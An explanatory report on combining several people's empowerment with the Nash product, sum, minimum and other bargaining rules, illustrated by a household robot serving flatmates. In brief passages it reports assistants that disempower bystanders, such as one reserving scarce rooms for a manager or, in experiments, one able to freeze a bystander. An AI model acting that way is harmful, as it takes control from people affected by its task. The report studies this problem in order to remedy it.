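# Combining people's empowerment by Nash product and bargaining rules

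## What is empowerment, and what would it mean to bargain over it?

In AI research, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence later states of the world. Researchers first proposed it as a drive for robots and simulated animals, and later as a goal for AI assistants. They reasoned that an assistant that raises a person's empowerment leaves that person able to do more, whatever they want. Most of this work involves one assistant and one person. When an assistant serves several people, more control for one can mean less for another, so its designers need a way to decide how much each person gets.

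Bargaining theory offers possible rules for combining people's empowerment. This branch of game theory began with a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, and it studies how people with partly conflicting interests might divide what they can gain together. Its best-known rule picks the outcome that makes the product of everyone's gains largest. No published paper appears to apply that rule to the empowerment of several people. The definitions and theorems below come from the separate literatures on empowerment and bargaining. Substituting empowerment for utility in bargaining theory is this report's own derivation from those literatures, as are the examples set in a shared flat.

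Ana and Ben own a flat and have a household robot. The hallway is full of moving boxes. The robot can shift them, but the only free space is in the two passages that lead to the bedrooms, so clearing Ana's way means blocking Ben's. The same problem arises in offices. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate their work. This can happen without the assistant intending any harm or knowing what the others had planned.

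### Control as channel capacity

The simplest way to measure someone's control is to count the actions open to them. Players of the board game Othello do something like this when they look at "mobility", the number of legal moves in a position. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), started from that idea but saw that different actions can have the same result, and that one action can have different results on different occasions. To deal with both problems, they used information theory and treated the world as a communication channel. The person's choice of action is the signal sent, and the later state of the world is the signal received. If an observer could work out from the later state exactly what the person did, the action made a difference. If the later state is the same whatever the person does, no information gets through and the person has no control.

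Two quantities make this exact. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that the later state S reveals, on average, about the action A. It depends on how often the person chooses each action. The capacity of the channel is the largest value that mutual information can reach over all possible ways of choosing, and this capacity is the person's empowerment:

E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions.

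A may be a single action or a sequence of n actions, in which case S is the state n steps later. In the original definition, S is what the agent's own sensors register, so a lamp that Ana switches on in a room she can never see adds nothing to her empowerment. Later work on assistants mostly uses the state of the environment instead.

When each action has one certain outcome, the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcomes (their average unpredictability), which is highest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states a person can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in an introduction to the field also titled *Empowerment*. Suppose Ana is in her bedroom and can walk to the kitchen, the bathroom or the balcony, or stay where she is. Her four actions lead to four distinct states, so her empowerment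 is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now the robot stacks boxes across the way to the balcony. Ana can still set off in that direction, but she ends up in her bedroom, as if she had stayed put. Her four actions now lead to three distinct states, so her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Klyubin and colleagues would count the two actions with the same effect as one "logical" action.

Bits are easier to picture when converted back into a number of outcomes. Two to the power of E gives this option count, which for Ana is 4 before the boxes and 3 after. When chance affects the outcome, the option count need not be a whole number. A two-way switch that does the opposite of what Ana intends 11 per cent of the time has a capacity of about half a bit, or roughly 1.4 options, where a reliable switch would give 2. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard procedure for computing capacity in noisy cases,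 adjusts the probabilities of the actions step by step until the mutual information stops rising.

These numbers also depend on the horizon, which is how far ahead one looks. On an open floor of square tiles, where a person can step in four directions or stand still, one step can reach 5 tiles (2.3 bits). Five steps can reach 61 tiles (5.9 bits), because many of the 3,125 possible five-step sequences end on the same tile. Whoever sets the horizon and decides which states count as different therefore influences everyone's score.

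### What people could do and what they do

Capacity depends on whether Ana could go out on the balcony, not on whether she ever does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a different quantity, called effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, calculated from how the person and the assistant actually behave and added up over time, with later moments counting for less. The choice is partly practical, because a learning algorithm has samples of what people do but none of the other ways they might have behaved.

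Capacity and effective empowerment can differ widely. Suppose Ana goes to the kitchen 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among her other three actions. When nothing blocks her way, her capacity is 2 bits, but the mutual information under her actual habits is only about 0.63 bits. It would be zero if she always went to the kitchen. When the boxes cut off the balcony, her capacity falls by 0.42 bits, while her effective empowerment falls by 0.07. The choice of measure therefore matters a good deal when dividing control among several people, because effective empowerment makes someone with settled habits appear to have little to lose. Papers use the term inconsistently (Yang and colleagues use "empowerment" for the effective kind). From here on, "empowerment" without an adjective means capacity.

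### Why an assistant might aim at it

Helpful machines are more usually designed to infer what a person wants from their behaviour and then help them get it. Myers and colleagues point out that people act against their own stated goals, do not always know their goals, and change them. An assistant that guesses wrong can then pursue the wrong goal very effectively. An assistant that raises a person's empowerment does not need to guess their goals. Salge and colleagues illustrate the appeal by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, and without working out when they might need one.

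*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) argues for treating assistance as an empowerment problem, and tests an approximation of empowerment that takes little compute with real users in a simulated remote-control task. Myers and colleagues later proved a theorem that assumes the person's possible goals are spread evenly over the states of the world, every state can eventually be reached, and the person is more likely to take actions that serve their goal better. Under these assumptions, effective empowerment over a long enough horizon gives a lower bound on the (squared) reward the person obtains, averaged over those goals. The averaging may weaken the argument, because a real user has particular goals, which an even spread over all conceivable ones may describe badly.

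Salge and colleagues warn that an algorithm that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state that offers few options. For example, a person who wants to spend the afternoon in the bath with the door locked gains nothing from a wider choice of rooms.

The recent evidence comes from programming. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write the predictable stretch of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. The training signal was a language model's estimate of how predictable the next piece of text was, which is a proxy for empowerment rather than a computation of channel capacity. The study was small, and each programmer worked on a program that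 nobody else was using, so one person's gain could not leave another worse off.

In a shared world, the channel from Ana's actions to later states depends on everything else in the flat, including what Ben does and where the robot puts the boxes. Her empowerment therefore depends on the robot's behaviour, as does Ben's, and a change that makes two of Ana's outcomes distinct may make two of Ben's indistinguishable. Yang and colleagues study the case where the assistant serves only one of the two people. They define bystander disempowerment as a fall in the other person's (effective) empowerment relative to its level under some reference behaviour of the assistant. They found it in 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated grid layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

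### The bargaining problem

A robot that serves both Ana and Ben cannot treat either as a bystander. Bargaining theory describes their situation with two objects. The first is the feasible set, which contains every pair of scores that some agreement could bring about. Here the scores are bits of empowerment, and each behaviour open to the robot contributes one pair. The second is the disagreement point, the pair of scores they have if they reach no agreement. It is hard to decide what this point should be for people who share an assistant, and there are several candidates. For now, we use the scores they have if the robot leaves the boxes in the hallway, where the boxes limit each person to two reachable places.

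| What the robot does | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the boxes in the hallway | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clears Ana's passage, blocks Ben's | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clears Ben's passage, blocks Ana's | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between those two | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Puts half the boxes in each passage | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.34 |

Among the feasible outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the one with the largest product of gains over that point. Without the restriction, two losses would multiply to a positive number. In the flat example, the solution is the last row.

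Bargaining theory normally assumes that the feasible set is convex, since people can always agree to a lottery and value it at the average of its prizes. A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A coin toss gives Ana and Ben the average of their empowerment only if they learn how the coin fell before they act. Salge and colleagues report that an agent that cannot tell which state the world is in has at most the average of its empowerment across those states, and often less. If Ana and Ben aren't told the result, both could therefore be worse off than the table suggests.

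### Why the product?

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) lists conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proves that only one rule, maximizing the product of gains, meets them all. Multiplying gains is therefore less arbitrary than it looks. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the modern form, which has four conditions.

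- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an outcome if another feasible one would give somebody more and nobody less.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, both get the same.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's scores by a positive constant, disagreement score included, does not change which outcome the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options drop out, but the outcome the rule picked and the disagreement point remain, the rule still picks that outcome.

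Nash built scale invariance into his set-up instead of numbering it among his conditions. His utility functions represent only a person's preferences among outcomes and lotteries, so doubling every number in one leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. The fourth condition is the most disputed, and replacing it produces other bargaining rules.

In the proof for two people, we measure gains from the disagreement point, so that this point is (0, 0), and find the feasible point with the largest product. By scale invariance, we can rescale each person's scores so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). The whole feasible set then lies on or below the line where the two gains sum to 2. If a feasible point lay above that line, then by convexity we could move a small distance from (1, 1) towards it and reach a feasible point (1 + εa, 1 + εb) with a + b greater than zero. The product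 there is 1 + ε(a + b) + ε²ab, which exceeds 1 when ε is small enough, and that contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum.

We can then draw a large square that encloses the feasible set, has one side on that line, and is symmetric between the two people. If the square were the feasible set, the rule would have to pick (1, 1), because symmetry requires equal gains and Pareto optimality requires the highest equal gains available. The true feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition the rule must pick (1, 1) there too. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into the point with the largest product.

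Nash illustrated the result with two men, Bill and Jack, who own nine small items between them and value them differently. In his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Two rival rules give different outcomes. The sum rule, which picks the outcome with the largest total gain, would leave the ball with Bill because it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which have a higher total (18 against 17) but a lower product (56). The maximin rule, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible, would keep Nash's trade except that Jack would keep his knife with probability 7/8, giving each man an expected gain of 6.75.

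### What changes when the scores are bits

Bargaining over empowerment instead of utility uses the same mathematics, but some of the reasons for using it no longer clearly hold. Utility in Nash's sense comes from a person's own preferences, whereas empowerment is calculated from a model of the flat, so Ben may prefer the outcome in which he has fewer options. Empowerment is also measured in bits, a fixed unit, so the argument that the scale of each person's numbers is arbitrary would need further work to apply here.

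Nash's 1950 paper is restricted to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Ana and Ben's case is different because either can leave a bicycle in the hallway without the other's consent, and if they reach no agreement, each still lives with whatever the other does.

Three different ideas carry Nash's name. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, such that no player would do better by changing only their own. It describes how people who act independently might end up behaving, and it need not be good for any of them. The Nash bargaining solution is the rule defined above. The two are connected. Kıbrıs describes a game from Nash's later work in which two people each name a demand, and incompatible demands lead to disagreement with some probability. As that probability approaches one, the equilibrium of the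 game approaches the bargaining solution. A robot that computes the solution for Ana and Ben doesn't play such a game, though. It acts more like an arbitrator, so the case for the rule has to rest on whether its conditions are fair. The third idea, Nash social welfare, measures how well a whole group is doing by multiplying everyone's scores together, often without subtracting a disagreement point.

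## Is multiplying people's empowerment different from adding it?

Nash social welfare multiplies everyone's scores, so its effect depends on whether empowerment is measured in bits or as an option count. Multiplying people's option counts ranks outcomes in the same order as adding their bits, so both rules always lead to the same choice of behaviour for the assistant. Multiplying the bits is a different rule and can lead to a very different choice.

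### Why multiplying options amounts to adding bits

When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the option count, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If Ana has 16 options and Ben has 4, the product is 64, and log₂ 64 is 6, which is the sum of Ana's 4 bits and Ben's 2. Writing N for an option count and E for bits:

log₂(N_A × N_B) = log₂ N_A + log₂ N_B = E_A + E_B.

A logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises, so the outcome with the largest product of option counts also has the largest sum of bits. This holds for any number of people. It also holds when chance affects the outcomes, because the option count is then defined as two to the power of E.

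The identity also holds for two other ways of measuring empowerment, because both are logarithms. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, let the person react to events along the way and count whole distinguishable trajectories instead of final states. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use a rival measure that gives log₂ k bits to someone who can attain any of k goals for certain. These papers define the logarithm for one person, and the extension to a product over several people is derived from their definitions.

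If Ana's and Ben's choices do not interfere with each other, the product of their option counts, 64, is the number of ways they can together make the flat turn out. The product would also be 64 if Ana had 64 options and Ben had one.

### Three policies

Suppose the robot must follow one of three policies, or complete plans for how it behaves. Policy 1 devotes the robot and all the shared space to Ana. She can reach 128 distinct outcomes, and Ben ends up in the same state whatever he does. Under Policy 2, Ana can reach 16 outcomes and Ben can reach 4. Under Policy 3, each can reach 5. We set the disagreement point at zero bits for both people, so each person's score is also their gain. A different disagreement point could change the choice of policy.

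| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options (Ana, Ben) | 128, 1 | 16, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Bits (Ana, Ben) | 7, 0 | 4, 2 | 2.32, 2.32 |
| Product of option counts | 128 | 64 | 25 |
| Sum of bits | 7 | 6 | 4.64 |
| Product of bits | 0 | 8 | 5.39 |
| Smaller of the two scores in bits | 0 | 2 | 2.32 |

The product of option counts and the sum of bits are both highest under policy 1, which leaves Ben with no choice. A person without control has an option count of 1, so including them doesn't change the product of option counts. But they have 0 bits, so the product of bits is 0 whatever everyone else's scores are.

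Policy 2 has the largest product of bits. For two people, the product equals a quarter of their squared total minus a quarter of the squared gap between them, so it rises with the total and falls as the gap widens. Policy 3 has no gap, but its total is too small. It would have the largest product if it gave each person 8 options, which is 3 bits each, since 3 × 3 is 9. Maximin selects policy 3 as it stands, even though switching from policy 2 removes more than two thirds of Ana's options and only raises Ben's from 4 to 5.

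*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) points out that even a sum with equal weights is a choice about how people should count. Adding people's empowerment in bits treats one more bit as equally valuable whoever gets it.

Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment, as a possible remedy for bystander disempowerment. They looked at 106 grid layouts in which an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the user collected less reward and the bystander more. By the identity above, the experiment also tested a product of option counts, if we compute the counts from effective empowerment instead of capacity. We would expect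 some layouts not to improve under a rule that lets one person's large gain offset another's loss, but the experiment does not establish that this was the cause.

### What one person's bit is worth against another's

When option counts are multiplied, a one-bit gain for Ana always offsets a one-bit loss for Ben, however many bits either already has. This still favours the person with fewer options, because one bit is a doubling, so taking Ben from 1 option to 2 counts for as much as taking Ana from 64 to 128. For a given total number of options, the product is lower when they are divided less equally, but the division of a given total number of bits doesn't affect it.

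We can find the exchange rate for the product of bits by taking its natural logarithm, ln E_A + ln E_B, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A small gain for someone with E bits raises this sum by the gain divided by E, so each person's gain is weighted by 1/E. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same weights for rewards from the slope of Nash welfare, where each person's gain counts in inverse proportion to what that person already has. At policy 2, a small gain in bits counts twice as much for Ben as for Ana. The difference is larger when measured in options, because an extra option also adds fewer bits for someone who already has many options. One more option counts about eight times as much for Ben as for Ana, compared with four times under the product of option counts.

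A small percentage rise in one person's bits therefore roughly offsets an equal percentage fall in another's. For larger changes, a doubling offsets a halving, so the product stays at 8 if Ana goes from 4 bits to 8 while Ben falls from 2 to 1. In options, Ana must go from 16 to 256 to make up for Ben's fall from 4 to 2. The sum of bits would rise from 6 to 9, so the change would be a clear improvement under addition.

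This can be an advantage, because bits of empowerment are sometimes of little use to the person who has them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer an interface that gives a person wide influence over details irrelevant to any goal they might have. If bits are added, Ana's influence over many such details can outweigh the last useful choices Ben has. If bits are multiplied, each further detail Ana can influence counts for less, although its value never falls to zero.

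The product's protection of the worst-placed person has limits. An example in *The Cost of EFX* (2026), a paper on dividing indivisible goods, compares a division that gives three people utilities of 6, 5 and 1 with one that gives them 5, 5 and 1.1. The products are 30 and 27.5, so a 20 per cent gain for the best-placed person outweighs a 10 per cent gain for the worst-placed. Something similar happens in the flat if policy 1 leaves Ben with three options instead of one. His empowerment rises from 0 to 1.58 bits, which raises the product from 0 to 11.1. Policy 1's split of 128 and 3 options then beats policy 2's split of 16 and 4, which has a product of 8.

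### When someone has no control at all

Ben's zero under policy 1 eliminates a policy that gives him nothing, which many people would welcome. The difficulty arises when somebody has zero under every policy. Suppose a third resident, Cleo, is in bed with a broken leg and cannot affect anything within the horizon. Her factor is 0 whatever the robot does, so all three policies score 0, and the product of bits gives no reason to prefer policy 2 to policy 1. The sum avoids this problem because adding 0 leaves each policy's total unchanged.

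Such cases are easy to construct. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined, the bystander starts boxed into a corner. In some of their experiments, the assistant can also freeze the bystander for three time steps, which is as far ahead as they measure empowerment.

Fair division, the study of how to share out goods, has the same problem. *Diversity-Fair Online Selection* (2025) sets aside cases where the best attainable Nash welfare is zero, because any guarantee measured against zero holds trivially. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three people and three items. Two people want only the first item, and the third person wants only the other two items. One of the first two people must get nothing they want, so every division has a product of zero, even the one that gives everything to the third person.

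Their repair, which comes from earlier work by Caragiannis and colleagues, first keeps only the outcomes in which as many people as possible have more than zero. It then picks the one with the largest product, counting only the people who have more than zero. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) adapts this definition to problems with limits on who may receive what, and notes that it reduces to the ordinary product whenever some outcome gives everybody more than zero.

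In the flat, the repaired rule picks policy 2, as if Cleo were not there. Its drawback is that the first step considers only how many people have some empowerment, not how much they have. A switch that obeys its user 56 per cent of the time gives that person about 0.01 bits. The rule puts giving such a switch to someone who has nothing ahead of any gain, however large, for people who already have something. The second step also leaves out anyone who stays at zero. If the robot can help either Ben or Cleo but not both, the loss to the one it doesn't help has no effect on the choice between them.

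Another repair is to add a small constant c to everyone's bits before multiplying. Cleo's factor is then c under every policy, so the ranking again depends on Ana and Ben. However, nothing about the flat determines the right value of c, and different values can favor different policies. Suppose one policy gives Ana 7 bits and Ben none, and another gives Ana 2 bits and Ben 0.1. With c at 0.01, the second policy scores higher, 0.22 to 0.07. With c at 1, the first scores higher, 8 to 3.3. As c grows, the ranking approaches that of the sum of bits, and in the three-policy example the choice switches to policy 1 once c exceeds 8. Adding c is equivalent to setting the disagreement point at minus c bits, which is less control than anyone can have.

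### Averaging before or after multiplying

Addition and multiplication also differ when outcomes vary by chance or from day to day. We can average each person's bits before or after adding them and get the same answer, but the order matters when we multiply. A fourth policy could mirror policy 1, giving Ben 7 bits and Ana none. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between these two policies, each person expects 3.5 bits. Multiplying these averages gives 12.25, which is higher than policy 2's product. But whichever policy the coin selects, one person has no control and the product is 0, so the average product is also 0.

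Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) discuss the same choice for rewards in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They multiply first and then average, because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and balanced only across many. Classical bargaining theory averages first, so Ana and Ben had a product of 0.25 from the coin toss over the moving boxes, even though either result leaves one of them with no gain.

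Many papers use the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product for n people, and call that Nash social welfare. Taking the root doesn't change the ranking of single outcomes, but it can matter when we average over time. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) note this for changing environments in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*. Suppose Ana and Ben could each have 4 bits today and 1 bit tomorrow, or 2.8 bits on both days. The average product is higher for the uneven plan (8.5 against 7.84), while the average geometric mean is higher for the steady one (2.8 against 2.5). The formula for an assistant that acts over many days therefore also needs to specify whether to take the root before averaging.

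### From the sum to the minimum

The sum, the product and maximin all belong to a family of rules called power means. To compute a power mean of people's bits, we raise each person's bits to a power p, take the average, and raise the result to the power 1/p. As Fan and colleagues set out, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As p approaches 0 we get the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity we get the minimum. The lower p is, the more a single low score pulls down the result. Every rule with p below 1 satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says it is an improvement to move some of a good from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order. If we could move one bit from Ana to Ben at policy 2, both would have 3. The product would rise from 8 to 9, and the sum would stay at 6.

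*Funding Public Projects* (2020) reports that people often see the Nash product as a compromise between utilitarian welfare (the sum) and egalitarian welfare (the minimum). In the three-policy example, the exact position of the compromise hardly matters, because policy 2 comes out best for every p between about −4.3 and 0.8. The problem of zeros, however, arises only when p is 0 or lower. With p at one half, Cleo adds nothing to any policy's score and policy 2 still wins, so a designer can avoid the problem without giving up on equality. But the designer then loses the product's insensitivity to the scale of each person's scores. According to *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), the Nash rule is the only member of the family with this property, and the sum is the only one for which each person's zero point does not matter.

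A rule's value of p in this family also depends on the unit we use to measure empowerment. Multiplying people's option counts is the p = 0 rule if we measure in options and the p = 1 rule if we measure in bits. Of the three named rules, only the minimum makes the same choice in both units, because the person with the fewest bits also has the fewest options.

The rules diverge most when a large group gains a little and one person who is already badly off loses a lot. Suppose everyone in a block of flats has 4 bits of empowerment except one resident, who has 2. A new policy would give each of the others an extra 0.05 bits, or about 3.5 per cent more options, at that resident's expense. The table shows how far the resident's empowerment could fall before the policy stopped being an improvement under each rule. It includes the harmonic mean (p = −1), which lies between the product and the minimum.

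| Number of others who gain | Sum of bits | Product of bits | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.77 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.000008 | 0.28 | 2 |

With a hundred neighbours, the sum lets the robot take everything from the one resident, while the product of bits stops it at 0.58 bits, or about one and a half options. With a thousand, the product still rules out exactly zero, but it lets the robot leave the resident with eight millionths of a bit, which is practically nothing. The product of bits therefore protects one person well against a few others but poorly against a crowd. The minimum protects the resident however many neighbours there are, but it would also block a policy that took a hundredth of a bit from the resident and doubled everyone else's options.

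## What does scale invariance achieve when control is already measured in bits?

Scale invariance is one of the main arguments for multiplying people's utilities, because there is no settled way to compare one person's units of utility with another's. Empowerment is measured in bits, which are the same unit for everyone, so the argument applies only partly to it.

### Why utilities need it

Kıbrıs describes a country that wants to join the European Union and must agree with it on a tariff between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 minus the tariff, the country's utility is the tariff, and both get zero if the talks fail. The Nash rule sets the tariff at one half. Doubling the Union's utility numbers changes only the notation, not what either side wants, and the Nash rule still gives one half. But the sum of utilities, which was the same for every tariff, is now highest at a tariff of 0, and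 the maximin tariff rises from one half to two thirds.

Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* describes colleagues who share a radio, each of whom likes one station and gets nothing from the others. Suppose six like jazz and four like news. Maximizing the sum of their enjoyment gives jazz the whole day, maximin splits the day evenly, and the Nash product gives 60 per cent to jazz and 40 per cent to news. If one news fan now claims to enjoy the news ten times as much as anyone else enjoys their station, maximizing the sum gives news the whole day. If that person instead claims to enjoy it half as much, maximin gives news two thirds of the day. The Nash split stays the same in both cases, so nobody gains by exaggerating or understating how much they enjoy their station.

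That protection against false claims matters less for empowerment, because the assistant computes people's bits from a model and does not have to ask them. Real bargainers do not always respect scale invariance in experiments, but that alone is no reason for an arbitrator to give it up.

### From scale invariance to the product

Moulin considers rules that rank every pair of outcomes consistently, treat people alike, and count it as an improvement when one person gains and nobody loses. If the scores are positive, the Nash product is the only such rule that is scale invariant, meaning that its ranking never changes when one person's scores are rescaled. This result is stronger than the product's uniqueness among power means because it also excludes rules of every other form.

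An argument for two people shows why. Suppose a rule ranks (4, 1), meaning 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben, above (2, 2). If we halve all of Ana's scores and double all of Ben's, scale invariance requires the ranking to stay the same, so (2, 2) ranks above (1, 4). But a rule that treats people alike must rank (1, 4) and (4, 1) equally, so (2, 2) also ranks above (4, 1), a contradiction. The same steps rule out the opposite ranking. The two pairs must therefore rank equally, and they have the same product. Likewise, any other pair of positive scores is as good as the equal pair with the same product. Larger equal pairs are better than smaller ones, so the product settles every comparison.

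Moulin also shows that the sum is the only rule of this kind that is unaffected by where each person's zero is set. Any rule that depends only on the scores must therefore be affected by people's scales, their zeros, or both. Utilities in Nash's sense have neither a fixed scale nor a fixed zero, so a product of utilities needs an outside reference point.

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, supply one. They assume a distinguished alternative, the origin, which is one of the worst states for everybody, and they measure each person's gain from there. Their criteria for a reasonable social ranking include Pareto optimality, equal treatment of people, continuity, and a requirement that the ranking of two alternatives depends only on how people value those two and the origin. The product of gains over the origin is the only rule that meets the criteria. Empowerment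 fits their main assumption unusually well, because nobody can have less control than zero bits.

Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, require a continuous ranking, so tiny changes in scores cannot overturn a clear preference. The ranking must also stay the same when each person's scores are multiplied by a different positive constant, and it must satisfy the strong Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. When all scores are positive, the rule must then be a Cobb–Douglas function, a product where each person's score has its own positive exponent, such as E_A² × E_B. The exponents must be equal, which gives the Nash product, only if we also require the rule to treat people alike.

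Their other results show that no rule meets these conditions if scores can be zero. Cleo, who cannot affect anything from her bed, scores zero, so the product stays at zero even when Ana gains and nobody loses. This violates the strong Pareto principle, as any other continuous, scale-invariant rule would in some cases. The product meets the conditions if we replace that principle with the weak Pareto principle, which requires an improvement only when everybody gains.

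If scores may also be negative, even the weak principle leaves only dictatorships, in which the ranking always follows the same person's scores. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of this. Control measured in bits is never negative, but gains over a disagreement point can be, which is a further reason for the Nash bargaining solution to exclude outcomes that leave anyone below that point.

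### What a common unit changes

Changing the base of the logarithm changes the unit of empowerment for everybody. With natural logarithms, each score is about 0.69 times as large as it is in bits. Policy 2, which gave Ana 4 bits and Ben 2, gives them 2.77 and 1.39 nats. The product falls from 8 to 3.84, and the products for the other policies fall by the same proportion.

The sum and maximin also keep their rankings under this change. In fact, Moulin shows that a common rescaling leaves the ranking of every power mean unchanged. The theorems above show that the product is the only acceptable rule when each person's scale is arbitrary, so they no longer apply once we accept that a bit of Ana's control and a bit of Ben's are comparable. A designer who still wants the product has to defend it for how it treats inequality, and that defense could support rules with p slightly above or below 0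 nearly as well.

Bargaining theorists have also noticed that the case for scale invariance depends on what one can compare. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues that when a welfare function is given from outside, the usual criticism of Nash's fourth condition loses its force, and scale invariance becomes the doubtful axiom. Utilities might also have a common unit. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, propose the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can perceive. They argue that because human perception has limited, measurable accuracy, these differences determine each person's utility function almost completely and allow comparisons between people. Empowerment is similar in that it counts only outcomes an observer could tell apart.

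### Where one person's bits are stretched

People's empowerment can differ in scale even when everyone's is measured in bits. If someone chooses among k actions at each step, and different sequences of choices always lead to distinct results, then n steps give kⁿ possible results, or n log₂ k bits. A person who acts twice as often therefore has twice as many bits of empowerment.

Suppose we look one hour ahead. Ana acts every ten minutes, so she acts six times. Ben, who walks with a frame, acts three times. The robot can follow plan X, which leaves Ana four actions to choose from at each step and Ben two, or plan Y, which leaves each of them three.

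| | Plan X: Ana, Ben (bits) | Plan Y: Ana, Ben (bits) | Sum (X, Y) | Product (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act three times | 6, 3 | 4.75, 4.75 | 9, 9.51 | 18, 22.6 |
| Ana acts six times | 12, 3 | 9.51, 4.75 | 15, 14.26 | 36, 45.2 |

When both act equally often, the sum and the product both select plan Y. When Ana acts faster, the sum selects plan X instead, which is worse for Ben. The product doubles for both plans, so it still selects plan Y. Scale invariance is useful here, since few people would say that Ben should have fewer choices because he walks slowly.

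Adding up empowerment over time, as Myers and colleagues do with effective empowerment, has a similar effect. A resident who is at home twice as many hours collects roughly twice as many bits from the same arrangement of the flat. Adding the residents' totals then favours whoever is at home more, but multiplying them does not.

Such a factor leaves the product's ranking of the robot's behaviours unchanged only if it is the same for all of them. If the robot makes Ben wait at doors so that he can act only twice an hour, that behaviour lowers his score, and with it the product, while other behaviours do not. The product should fall in this case, because Ben has lost control he could have kept.

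For the Nash product's scale invariance to cancel out a faster pace, the pace also has to multiply the score, and whether it does depends on what we count. If we count final positions on the open floor of square tiles, going from five steps to ten raises a person's score only from 5.9 bits to 7.8. On a large floor, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tiles a person can reach, which adds about 2 bits however many steps we start from. The sum ignores a fixed bonus like this. If we count whole trajectories instead, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, five steps give 11.6 bits and ten steps give exactly twice as many. Which rule is fair to Ben can therefore depend on which of these two reasonable definitions of empowerment we choose.

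Scale invariance may be most useful when designers cannot compute empowerment and have to estimate it. Fan and colleagues note that with Nash welfare in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the designer doesn't need to tune the relative size of each person's rewards. A similar benefit would apply if an assistant estimated Ana's control from her phone and Ben's from sensors on his walking frame. Even if neither estimate were in true bits, as long as each was off only by its own constant factor, the errors would not change which action gives the highest product.

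### When trivial options count

Other errors add bits instead of multiplying them. Suppose the model of the flat records which of eight mugs Ben is carrying but has no such detail about Ana. Ben can take any mug whatever the robot does, so each of his outcomes now comes in eight versions. His option count is eight times as large under each of the three policies, which adds 3 bits to his score. (If he picked up a mug at random, he would gain nothing, because empowerment counts only differences that his actions control.)

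| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits before (Ana, Ben) | 7, 0 | 4, 2 | 2.32, 2.32 |
| Bits with the mugs (Ana, Ben) | 7, 3 | 4, 5 | 2.32, 5.32 |
| Product of bits | 21 | 20 | 12.4 |
| Sum of bits | 10 | 9 | 7.64 |
| Smaller of the two scores | 3 | 4 | 2.32 |
| Product of gains if Ben's disagreement score is also 3 bits higher | 0 | 8 | 5.39 |

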